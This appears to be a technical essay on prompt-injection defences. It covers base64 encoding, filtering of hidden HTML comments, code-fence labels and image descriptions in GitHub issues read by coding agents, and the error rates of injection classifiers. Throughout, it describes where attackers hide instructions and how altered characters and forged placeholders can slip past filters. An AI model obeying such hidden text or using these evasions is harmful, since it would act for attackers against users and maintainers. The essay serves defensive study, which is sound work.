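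Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an order to reply with a single keyword. Without protection, GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed about half or more of these orders. Encoding the documents in base64 reduced this to 0.0% when the model was summarising and 1.8% when it was answering questions. But the model also became much worse at its ordinary tasks because it made mistakes in decoding. GPT-4 handled most of these tasks well, so Hines and colleagues recommended the method only for the most capable models.

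They chose base64 over simpler ciphers because it is much harder for an attacker to exploit. If the software replaces each letter with another, an attacker can write gibberish that becomes a readable instruction once encoded. To make the base64 version of a document contain even the word "password", the attacker would have to supply the six bytes described earlier, which aren't valid UTF-8 text.

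A later paper, *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), confirmed that base64 reduced attacks but found larger losses in performance, even for capable models. On emails, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 12.0% to 1.9%. But GPT-4's score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 83.0 to 44.6, and GPT-4o's score on maths problems in several languages fell from 53.1 to 5.2. The paper's own method gets separate answers from the model for the plain text, the base64 and a letter-shift cipher, then combines them. This brought the maths score back to 52.0, with 1.5% of the email attacks succeeding, but it requires several model calls per question.

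Other versions of spotlighting did badly once attackers adapted to them. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) inserted special markers throughout the untrusted text. Attacks prepared against an undefended Gemini 2.0 succeeded 13% to 75% of the time, depending on the method, and attacks prepared against the defence succeeded 65% to 82% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attack success rose from about 1% to more than 95% for a version that only marks where the text begins and ends. Neither test used base64, so the base64 version may hold up better, but the 2024 figures from Hines and colleagues cover only fixed attacks.

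A developer who still uses base64 spotlighting has to run the input filter before encoding the document, because otherwise the developer's own encoding hides the document from the filter.

### Ban, decode everything or allow by type

A filter can ban base64, decode all of it, or allow it only where the application expects it. Under the third policy, the developer lists which fields may contain encoded data and what type of data each may hold. The sender could mislabel the data, so the filter accepts data labeled as a PNG only if it decodes to a file that opens as one.

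| Input | Ban | Decode everything | Allow by field or declared type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo in an attachment field | Blocked | Inspected as an image | Inspected as an image |
| Certificate in a programming question | Blocked | Partly unreadable, so the rule for unread data decides | Allowed if it opens as a certificate |
| Unlabelled string in a programming question | Blocked | Decoded and judged | Blocked, unless the field allows code |
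| Encoded order in an email body | Blocked | Decoded and judged | Blocked |
| Encrypted text in an email body | Blocked | The rule for unread data decides | Blocked |

A ban on base64 suits fields such as a surname or a delivery note, where nobody needs it. Even there, the ban should cover only strings above a minimum length, or it will block words like "password", which is also valid base64. For email or a coding assistant, a ban would stop too much ordinary work.

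Allowing encoded data by its declared type is the strongest policy where labels exist. It settles most legitimate cases without guessing and keeps data the model doesn't need out of its input. For example, a 300-kilobyte photo becomes 400,000 characters of base64, which would only fill up a text prompt. The software can instead send the model the image itself or a short note that an image was there. Access tokens can stay in the part of the request that handles the login.

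Free text has no labels to identify encoded content, so the filter has to decode it and inspect the result. If a programmer pastes a string and asks why it won't decode, the model needs the exact string. The filter can let the string through uninspected and require the assistant to ask for approval before it runs code or sends anything in that conversation.

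## HTML comments and angle brackets in GitHub text read by coding agents

Programmers report bugs on GitHub by opening an issue, which has a title, a description and a thread of replies. They write the description in Markdown, a markup language in which backticks mark text as code. GitHub stores the text as typed and turns it into a formatted page when someone views the issue. A coding agent, which can read an issue and write code to resolve it, often receives the stored text instead of the formatted page.

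Markdown can contain HTML, so an issue may include a comment such as `<!-- Which version do you use? -->`. The page doesn't display the comment, but the agent receives it with the rest of the issue. Many projects put such comments in issue templates, which GitHub loads when someone starts a new issue, to tell contributors what to write under each heading. Contributors often leave them in because they don't show. Spammers used HTML comments to split words, but an attacker can now use one to give an agent instructions. Microsoft (2026) found a prompt injection in an HTML comment in a GitHub issue.

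Template comments can also be a nuisance without an attacker. In 2020 WordPress was copying text from GitHub into Trac, its bug tracker, and the notes for contributors appeared there in full. In *Strip HTML comments from PR comments pushed to Trac tickets*, garrett-eclipse (2020) asked the site's developers to remove the comments, and they did.

### What Copilot, Claude Code and the MCP server remove

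One of GitHub's rules for the agents it hosts is that all context must be visible. GitHub explains in a post that otherwise a malicious user could hide directions in an issue and trick a maintainer into starting an agent on it. In line with this rule, the Copilot coding agent doesn't receive text entered as an HTML comment in an issue or pull request comment, according to GitHub's documentation.

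GitHub's *Application card* describes the measure more loosely, as filtering "hidden characters", and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* gives HTML comments as an example of such characters. The term is a little misleading because an HTML comment consists of ordinary letters and punctuation. A filter that looks only for joiners and tag characters would leave it in place.

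Anthropic's Claude Code action runs the company's coding agent inside GitHub's automation system. The *Security* page of its documentation lists what the action strips from incoming text and warns that "new bypass techniques may emerge". It recommends reviewing the raw text from outside contributors before Claude processes it.

GitHub's MCP server, which damages some Persian words by removing certain invisible characters, also filters HTML by default. The table compares the three products based on their documentation and the MCP server's code.

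| Content | Copilot coding agent | Claude Code action | GitHub's MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | Removes | Removes | Removes |
| Invisible characters | Removes | Removes | Removes those on a fixed list |
| Hidden HTML attributes | Not stated | Removes | Removes |
| Text descriptions of images | Not stated | Removes | Keeps |
| Suspicious labels on code blocks | Not stated | Not stated | Removes |

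Screen readers read image descriptions aloud, and an agent that can't open a screenshot may have no other information about it. But most sighted visitors never see these descriptions, which makes them a convenient place to hide instructions.

The Claude Code action also strips HTML entities, which are codes for characters. For example, writers use `&lt;` to display an angle bracket outside a code block. A filter that deletes an entity instead of converting it removes a character that visitors can see.

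Labels on code blocks are a less well-known place to hide text. A block usually starts with three backticks, and the author can add the name of a programming language after them so that GitHub colours the code correctly. The page doesn't display this label. In an example from GitHub, the label contains a request for a list of the user's private repositories, while the visible code only prints "Hello, world!".

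The MCP server keeps a code block's label only if it is a single word of at most 48 characters, made up of letters, digits and five punctuation marks. This allows `c++` and `c#` but removes a sentence. It also removes `rust,ignore`, which Rust programmers use for examples that shouldn't be run, because it contains a comma. The agent then loses a hint about the language but none of the code. A list of known language names would be stricter, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

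All three products can also restrict whose text the agent receives. Copilot never receives comments from people without write access to the project. The Claude Code action can be limited to comments from listed users, and the MCP server has an optional "lockdown" mode that withholds outsiders' text in public projects. These rules stop both hidden and visible injections from strangers, but an agent that sorts bug reports from the public can't use them.

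### For and against deleting comments

In *Invisible character filtering*, SamMorrowDrums wrote that the filter planned for the MCP server would make any prompt injection attempt visible but would not prevent it. A person who approves an agent's actions could then see from what the agent had read why it was behaving strangely. The plan called for plain string parsing, without any AI model to detect attacks, and for few false positives.

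The best argument for deleting HTML comments is that maintainers can't see them on the rendered page. A maintainer who reads an issue and assigns it to an agent is vouching only for the visible text. If the agent also receives a hidden comment, it may act on text that the maintainer never saw.

The argument is weaker when nobody reads the issue first, because an unattended agent will receive an attacker's instruction whether it is hidden or visible. SamMorrowDrums accepted this and advised the makers of unattended agents to treat everything that comes through MCP as potentially hostile.

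Deleting comments also causes problems. A template comment may explain what an answer refers to, such as "2.1" under a vague heading. Some bots put a comment in their own posts so they can find and update those posts later, and an agent that reads filtered text can't see these markers. An agent that edits a description may also save the filtered version, which would delete the template's notes for everyone.

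Most of these losses are small or avoidable. A project can put the template's notes in the agent's instructions, in a file that outsiders can't change without approval. A filter could also keep any comment that matches the project's template word for word. An attacker couldn't add new words to such a comment, much as an attacker can't hide text in a tag sequence when the filter allows only the recommended flags.

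Unlike other HTML comments, those inside code blocks are visible on GitHub. Someone who asks why a web page displays incorrectly may paste HTML that contains comments, and deleting them gives the agent less than the maintainer sees. An attacker also gains little by putting an instruction there, since anyone who opens the page can read it. As with spam filters, the harm from false blocks has to be weighed against the harm from missed attacks. Hardly any comments in code blocks are hidden attacks, while a false block damages the text that the question is about.

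### How `<int>` disappeared from a bug report

On 12 March 2026 a user asked an agent to read an issue through GitHub's MCP server and repeat the first code example. The issue contained this line:

`let ptr: mut_raw_ptr<int> = raw_new int;`

The agent reported this one:

`let ptr: mut_raw_ptr = raw_new int;`

The missing `<int>` would have told the compiler what type of value the pointer refers to. Types that take another type in angle brackets are often called generics, and they are common in C++, C#, Java, Rust and TypeScript. The user was working with GPT-5.3-Codex and had also tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the fault was in the server.

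The server passes each description through bluemonday, a library that cleans HTML. The library keeps 29 kinds of HTML element, such as paragraphs, tables and links, and removes other tags. Under the rules of HTML, `<int>` is a tag with an unknown name, so the library removes it. Putting the code in backticks doesn't prevent this, because the library doesn't interpret Markdown.

The damage is worse for nested types. An HTML tag runs from the opening bracket to the next closing one, so `Map<String, List<Integer>>` becomes `Map>`.

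The damaged line still looks like code, so the error is hard to notice. An agent investigating a bug might report that the programmer forgot to specify a type. The maintainer would see the type on the page and conclude that the model had made a mistake.

### Placeholders that an attacker could forge

The developer lawrence3699, in *fix*, proposed a repair on 9 April 2026. The server would hide the angle brackets in code from the HTML filter and put them back afterwards:

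1. Remove invisible characters and suspicious code labels.
2. Find the code blocks and replace each angle bracket in them with a placeholder.
3. Run the HTML filter, which ignores the placeholders.
4. Turn the placeholders back into angle brackets.

An automated review pointed out a flaw in the last step, which restored every placeholder in the text, including any that the issue's author had typed. An attacker could therefore write a tag outside any code block, using placeholders instead of brackets. The HTML filter would find no tag to remove, and the server would then create one by restoring the brackets.

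The same flaw appeared three weeks later in another proposal, *fix(sanitize): preserve angle brackets inside code blocks and inline code* (blackwell-systems, 2026). It extended the protection to inline code, the short pieces of code within a sentence. The reviewer jluocsa showed step by step how forged placeholders could restore a script tag.

A language model doesn't run scripts, so the restored tag would do the most harm if another program later put the text on a web page. Forged placeholders would also hide text poorly, because the text between them isn't inside a tag when GitHub displays the issue, so visitors would see it. Still, the server would be converting text after the filter had checked it.

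The reviewer offered three remedies. The server could delete the null character, an invisible control character that every placeholder contained, before creating any placeholders. It could search for existing placeholders and refuse or escape them. Or it could generate random placeholders each time, which an attacker couldn't predict. blackwell-systems chose to delete null characters, since the server already removed other invisible characters at that stage. Legitimate authors lose almost nothing, but security now depends on the order of the steps. A later programmer who moved the deletion to the end would reintroduce the vulnerability without causing any visible error.

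The other difficulty was finding the code. The proposal contained about 150 lines that searched for backticks and were meant to follow Markdown's rules. They accepted a closing row of backticks anywhere on a line, although Markdown requires it to be on its own line. Stray backticks inside a code block would therefore end the protection too early. The reviewer considered this acceptable because the filter would only delete some brackets it should have kept.

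On 31 May SamMorrowDrums, who was reviewing the proposal for the project, suggested using goldmark, an existing Markdown parser. A parser reads a whole document and works out its structure, including where each piece of code starts and ends. With goldmark, the protection needed only about 40 lines and also covered code marked by a four-space indent, which the earlier version had missed. blackwell-systems rewrote the proposal to use goldmark, but it was still open afterward, and the maintainers had not adopted lawrence3699's April version either.

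### The repair in GitHub's agentic workflows

GitHub had already dealt with a similar fault in another product, agentic workflows (gh-aw), which lets a project run agents automatically, for example to answer new issues. The gh-aw filter turned the angle brackets of tags into parentheses instead of deleting them.

When one agent posted a reply about F#, a programming language from Microsoft, its angle brackets were changed to parentheses. The line `[<Measure>] type rad` came out as `[(Measure)] type rad`, and `3.14<rad>` became `3.14(rad)`. The agent had almost certainly written valid code, but the version on the public page was invalid, and a maintainer complained. Using parentheses is better than losing the words inside the brackets, but it can make the damaged code look intentional, since `3.14(rad)` resembles a function call.

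GitHub's own coding agent wrote the repair, *Preserve angle brackets in code blocks and inline code spans during sanitization* (Copilot, 2026). The repaired filter separates code from the rest of the text, removes comments and converts tags only outside the code, then joins the pieces in their original order. It uses no placeholders that an attacker could forge. If the search for code fails with an error, the filter processes the whole text as before. This may damage an honest author's code, but the error doesn't let any HTML through.

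Other protections, including removing invisible characters and checking links, still apply to code. This makes sense because a tag character is as invisible inside a code block as outside it.

A maintainer, pelikhan, warned that Markdown parsers have different bugs, which might let someone create "unbalanced code regions". If the filter treats a comment as code but GitHub does not, visitors can't see the comment but the agent still receives it. The filter can also damage a legitimate example by failing to recognize a comment that GitHub displays as code. The project merged the fix on 21 March 2026, the day after Copilot proposed it.

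An automated review on the day of the merge found problems with how the filter recognised code. The filter could miss code blocks inside quotations and lists, and so keep damaging them. A later step in gh-aw repairs code blocks that an agent left unclosed, so the two steps could treat different text as code. The search for inline code could also become very slow on a long text with many unmatched backticks, which an attacker might exploit to overload the system.

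The table shows which code each repair protects, judging by its description and code.

| How the author marks the code | Proposal of 9 April | Proposal rewritten with goldmark | gh-aw repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of backticks above and below | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rows of tildes above and below | No | Yes | Yes |
| Backticks within a sentence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indentation by four spaces | No | Yes | No |
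| Rows of backticks inside a quotation | No | Yes | No |

### One issue under three policies

Suppose a bug report contains a template comment with a question about which version the author uses, followed by a code block with a line of Rust that includes a generic type. The last line gives the version in a paragraph tag. The tag also has an attribute, which is extra information that the page doesn't display.

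| Part of the issue | Visitor sees | Strip everything | Parse, then filter | Strip nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<!-- Which version do you use? -->` | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The comment |
| `let names: Vec<String> = load();` in a code block | The line as typed | `let names: Vec = load();` | The line as typed | The line as typed |
| `<p data-note="text for the agent">Version 2.1</p>` | Version 2.1 | Version 2.1 | Version 2.1 | The version and the hidden note |

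Only the policy that parses the Markdown first gives the agent what a visitor sees in all three rows. Stripping everything removes the hidden note but also damages the code, while stripping nothing leaves both intact. Parsing first does remove the template's question, but the answer "Version 2.1" is clear enough without it.

The parser is necessary because the characters next to an angle bracket don't show what the bracket does, whereas a filter can judge a Persian joiner from the letters around it. `<String>` is part of a program in a code block and a tag in ordinary prose, and the row of backticks that opens the code block may be hundreds of lines earlier. Backticks inside an HTML comment don't mark code, and a comment inside a code block is only text, so a filter that searches for comments and code separately can get both wrong. It has to work through the document from the beginning, as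 GitHub does when it renders the page.

The rule also applies when someone writes `Vec<String>` in a sentence without backticks. GitHub treats `<String>` as an unknown tag and displays only "Vec". A filter that does the same gives the agent an incomplete type, but the maintainer also sees only "Vec" and can ask the author to correct it.

### Shortcuts that avoid parsing

A filter that removed only real HTML tags, such as `<script>` and `<img>`, would keep the `<int>` in the bug report. But HTML has a button element and tag names are case-insensitive, so the filter would still turn `List<Button>` into `List`. It would also miss one of the hiding places that SamMorrowDrums listed, a tag with an invented name whose words are the instruction.

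Escaping the brackets as `&lt;` and `&gt;` preserves all the text, including hidden instructions, which the model can still read. Markdown also displays these escape codes literally inside code blocks, so when an agent posts escaped code there, readers see `Vec&lt;i32&gt;` instead of `Vec<i32>`.

A project could also keep the HTML filter for titles and drop it for descriptions. This would repair every code block with no parser to maintain, and is reasonable for anyone who considers damaged code a greater problem than hidden comments. But GitHub displays angle brackets in titles as typed, so the filter would remove text that visitors can see, while comments and hidden attributes in descriptions, which visitors can't see, would reach the agent. Titles need a filter for invisible characters more than one for HTML. The gh-aw repair also changes visible text in titles, such as `VBuffer<float32>`,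 unless the author puts it in backticks.

### Using the page itself

Even a good parser can interpret some text differently from GitHub's, so a Markdown filter has the same weakness as the web firewalls unless it uses the parser that renders the page.

GitHub can avoid this because it controls both the filter and the page. Its API can already return a description as rendered HTML as well as Markdown. A program could take the text from the rendered version, which omits the comments and keeps the code complete. It would still have to remove invisible characters and any attributes that the page doesn't display.

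An agent that only answers questions or sorts bug reports could work from the converted text. If an agent edits descriptions, however, saving that text would destroy the formatting and the template's comments. Such an agent could instead use a tool that replaces only a single passage in the stored Markdown, which would keep the comments without sending them to the model.

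## Suspicious words and altered characters in prompt-injection classifiers

For every rule so far, someone had to specify the allowed context, such as the letters that may surround a Persian joiner or the region codes that may follow a black flag. A prompt-injection classifier is an input filter that learns from examples instead. Its developers collect and label attacks and harmless texts, then train a small language model to tell them apart.

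Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot, "Can I ignore this warning?" A tokeniser splits the question into tokens, and the classifier turns each one into a list of numbers. It adjusts those numbers several times based on the other tokens, then calculates a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5, the software blocks the question.

Graham's spam filter gave each word a fixed probability, but a classifier can weigh "ignore" differently depending on the sentence. In principle, it can learn that ignoring a warning is ordinary and ignoring earlier instructions is suspicious. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, gave a similar question to ProtectAI v2, one of the best open classifiers at the time. The classifier put extremely high weight on "ignore" and classed the question as an attack.

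### Harmless sentences with typical attack words

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure this bias, which they call over-defence. They ranked words by frequency in collections of attacks and of harmless prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words, and three people with security expertise rated the rest from 1 to 5 for how often they appear in attacks. Li and Liu kept the 113 words with an average rating above 3.

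GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, 113 of each kind. After a second automatic check, people reviewed all 339 sentences. Because the sentences are all harmless, any alarm is a false block. The last column of the table gives the share of attacks each system caught in other test sets.

| System | False blocks, one word | Two words | Three words | Attacks caught |
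|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Deepset | 95% | 93% | 96% | 92% |
| Fmops | 95% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 24% | 52% | 54% | 49% |
| Lakera Guard | 10% | 7% | 20% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 4% | 14% | 21% | 79% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu) | 9% | 11% | 19% | 77% |

The first three classifiers flagged nearly everything, so extra suspicious words could hardly increase their false blocks. For most of the others, false blocks rose with the number of suspicious words. The subject matter may explain part of that rise, because 41 of the sentences with three suspicious words are technical, compared with 16 of those with one.

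Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) later removed the suspicious words and retested the sentences in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. The rate of false blocks fell from 11.5% to 1.7% for Prompt Guard 2, Meta's newer classifier, and from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI v2. It fell only from 58.5% to 47.7% for Lakera Guard and barely changed for Deepset. Single words therefore explain most of the errors of some classifiers but few of the errors of others.

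### How InjecGuard reduced the bias

Li and Liu trained a first version of their classifier, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using combinations of those tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch.

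False blocks on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and missed attacks fell slightly, from 24% to 23%. Li and Liu therefore call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". With 2,000 added sentences, false blocks fell further, to 7%, but missed attacks rose to 29%.

InjecGuard may have partly learned GPT-4o-mini's style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the extra training sentences from similar instructions. The published version of the paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renamed the classifier, and later tests under the new name support this suspicion.

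### Real questions about security

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) selected 872 harmless prompts about security, instructions and similar topics from public collections, and added 600 written for the test. Their best classifier, based on Microsoft's DeBERTa model, blocked 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31% of the selected public prompts and 48% of those written for the test.

They then added 419 harmless examples to the training data, all similar to the purpose-written prompts. False blocks on the purpose-written prompts fell to 0.1%, but on the public prompts they went from 31.4% to 31.0%, which is within the normal variation between training runs. The classifier had learned to accept the style of the added examples, which real users don't write in.

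Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. In one training run, 32% of these harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more and 63% scored 0.1 or less, so the errors were far from the boundary. The DeBERTa classifier blocked 59% of the public prompts with phrases like "act as a" and 25% of the others. A simpler classifier gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks.

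Shire and Kim also tried a short list of hand-written patterns, which caught 3.5% of attacks and blocked 23% of the harmless security-related prompts. The DeBERTa classifier caught more than 95% of attacks but blocked 38% of the same harmless prompts. Learning from examples greatly improved detection, but the classifier still often mistook discussions of attacks for attacks.

### Code and formatted text

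A coding agent's filter mostly receives web pages, files and database records. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers on data from two simulated agent environments. AgentDojo covers tasks such as email and banking and formats its data as YAML, while τ-bench covers customer service and uses JSON. Liu replayed the correct steps for each task, first without attacks, so that all the resulting data was harmless, and then with attacks inserted.

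The table shows false blocks at each classifier's default threshold. The last two columns show how many attacks each classifier caught when Liu set its threshold to allow 1% false blocks.

| Classifier | False blocks, AgentDojo | False blocks, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
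| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message that only confirmed a password change. It would have interrupted 60% of the AgentDojo tasks, because an agent reads several pieces of data per task and one false block can stop it.

PIGuard also flagged 24.6% of excerpts from README files, which introduce software projects. The flagged excerpts were full of HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu removed the markup, the rate fell to 5.6%. Another classifier, Sheltron, lets developers label the source of a text. Labelling τ-bench data as a tool result rather than as "other" supplied context missing from the text and cut Sheltron's false-block rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

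The context a classifier learns seems to depend on its training data. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with these instructions and 55.8% of those with new ones, so training on the wording didn't help when the context changed. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool results with hidden instructions, did best in both environments, although Liu found no overlap with the test attacks in the training sources checked.

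Training a classifier on attacks placed in one kind of text can make it block harmless text of the same kind. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), researchers trained Prompt Guard 2 further on attacks, including some placed in Wikipedia text. As it learned to catch those in Wikipedia text, the share of harmless Wikipedia text it blocked rose from 0% to 47%. For all other kinds of text, the share stayed at or below 3%.

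Specialised subjects cause both false alarms and missed attacks. One of Shire and Kim's classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless legal texts, although this figure varied widely between training runs. The same classifier blocked only 3% of harmless code but missed more than half of the attacks written in programming vocabulary.

Asking a general language model to judge each text doesn't avoid the problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four wordings of the instructions for such a judge. The wording that told the model to act as a security analyst caught the most attacks, 93%, but also flagged 91% of harmless emails.

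### Languages other than English

There is much less evidence on languages other than English. NotInject contains 84 multilingual sentences, but Li and Liu group their results by the number of suspicious words rather than by language, and Shire and Kim tested only English.

*Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports false-block rates below 2.1% for a system that translates prompts before classifying them. Its figures need some caution, because it claims detection above 96% in every language but gives 94.3% for Arabic with one model. *SingGuard* (2026) found that several models that screen for harmful content tend to miss unsafe prompts in languages other than English. Such screening is a different task from detecting prompt injection, but the finding suggests that users who don't write in English may get weaker protection as well as false blocks. Nobody seems to have measured false blocks on Persian or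 Malayalam text with correctly placed joiners.

### What an invisible character does to model tokens

A tokeniser may have a single token for "delete", which appears in thousands of the classifier's training examples. If someone puts an invisible joiner in the middle of the word, the tokeniser has to split the word around it. If the joiner isn't in the vocabulary, it may become a general "unknown" token.

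Altering the characters in a suspicious word can turn it into a sequence that was rare or absent in the classifier's training data. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes look-alike letters having the same effect on a classifier that detects AI-written text. Some tokenisers normalise text first, so the effect differs between classifiers. The larger model behind the filter was trained on far more text and may still recognise the word, so the attack can pass the filter and still work. Hackett et al. (2025), in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, found that altered characters defeated several of the guardrails they tested.

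### Clean the text, train on it, or report what is odd

The first response is to normalise the text before classifying it. The best recent measurements come from detectors of AI-written text, which have the same weakness. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), invisible characters made one detector wrongly flag 98.5% of human authors as using AI, and cleaning the text reduced this to 1.0%. For look-alike letters, a short, selected replacement table worked better than Unicode's full confusables list. The full list reversed more substitutions, but it increased false positives on unaltered human text for four of nine detectors, probably because it also rewrites ordinary letters.

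*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) cleans text more aggressively, removing all invisible format characters and all combining marks. That may suit English, but it would remove the joiner from the Persian word for "a letter" and the virama from Hindi words. It would also turn the Russian мой ("my", with a singular noun) into мои ("my", with a plural). If only the classifier reads the cleaned copy, the main model still receives the original, so the cleaning can only harm the classifier's judgement. But a garbled copy of a legitimate Russian message may look more suspicious to the classifier than the original would.

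The second response is to include altered text in the training data. Shire and Kim's classifiers, trained on similar alterations, caught 97% to 99% of 405 altered attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught 32%, but it caught only 37% of ordinary attacks in the same study, so the alterations explain little of its poor result. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that cleaning the training examples removes what a classifier would learn from them, and recommends training on the raw text and cleaning only when the classifier is in use.

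All 405 of those altered prompts were attacks, so the test can't show whether the classifiers had learned to treat any unusual character as a sign of an attack. If the training data has the same imbalance, a classifier could learn to block a mention of Toys-Я-Us, a physics question with Δt, or a gamer's "l33t". The remedy is to alter harmless examples as well. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) tested a classifier on harmless and harmful text, some of it altered. The classifier flagged 607 of 8,717 harmless messages (7%) and missed 11.5% of the harmful ones.

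The third response is to keep the two kinds of evidence separate. Software counts the unusual characters, cleans a copy of the text, and gives the classifier both the copy and the count. Yang and colleagues tested a skill-file filter that similarly combines a pattern search with a language model. On the same harmless files, two other scanners raised about 15 and 44 times as many false alarms as this filter.

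| Response | Honest text most at risk |
|---|---|
| Normalise first | Persian, Hindi, Russian and accented text, if the cleaning ignores context |
| Train on altered text | Brand names, formulas and slang that resemble altered attacks |
| Count every unusual character | Any message in a language that needs joiners or bidi controls |
| Count only misplaced characters | Samples from security researchers, text damaged by old software |

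Nobody seems to have compared these responses directly on prompt injections. Counting only misplaced characters looks safest for honest users, because the joiner and emoji rules have already excluded legitimate uses from the count. The count depends on those hand-written rules, so the classifier doesn't replace them.

### One attack in 10,000 inputs

Even a classifier with low error rates produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let q be the share of attacks among all inputs, f the share of harmless inputs it flags, and m the share of attacks it misses. The share of flagged inputs that are attacks is

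(1−m)q / ((1−m)q + f(1−q))

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and the classifier catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs. A million inputs would include 100 attacks, and the classifier would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, so only 95 of the 10,094 flagged inputs, or about 1 in 106, would be attacks. For half of the flagged inputs to be attacks, the classifier would have to flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless inputs.

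If outsiders can write only to certain fields, such as retrieved web pages and incoming email, the developer can run the classifier on those fields alone. Suppose they contain a tenth of the inputs and all of the attacks.

| What the classifier checks | Inputs checked | Attacks caught | False blocks | Attacks among flagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
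| Untrusted fields | 100,000 | 95 | 999 | About 1 in 12 |
| Untrusted fields, with 24.6% false blocks | 100,000 | 95 | 24,575 | About 1 in 260 |

The restriction removes nine-tenths of the false blocks and still catches every attack the original check caught. But in the last row, which uses PIGuard's false-block rate on README files, the narrower check produces more false blocks than the original check of everything. A developer therefore has to measure the rate on the text those fields actually contain. The calculation also assumes that attacks arrive only in those fields, but one could also arrive when a user pastes part of a web page into a chat.

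At the same 1% false-positive rate, an agent that reads 50 documents during a task has about a 39% chance of at least one false block, assuming the errors are independent. When the classifier checks everything, blocking outright is worthwhile only if one missed attack does more harm than about 105 false blocks. That threshold drops to about 11 when the classifier checks only untrusted fields. A false alarm does much less harm if a flag only leads to a request for approval.
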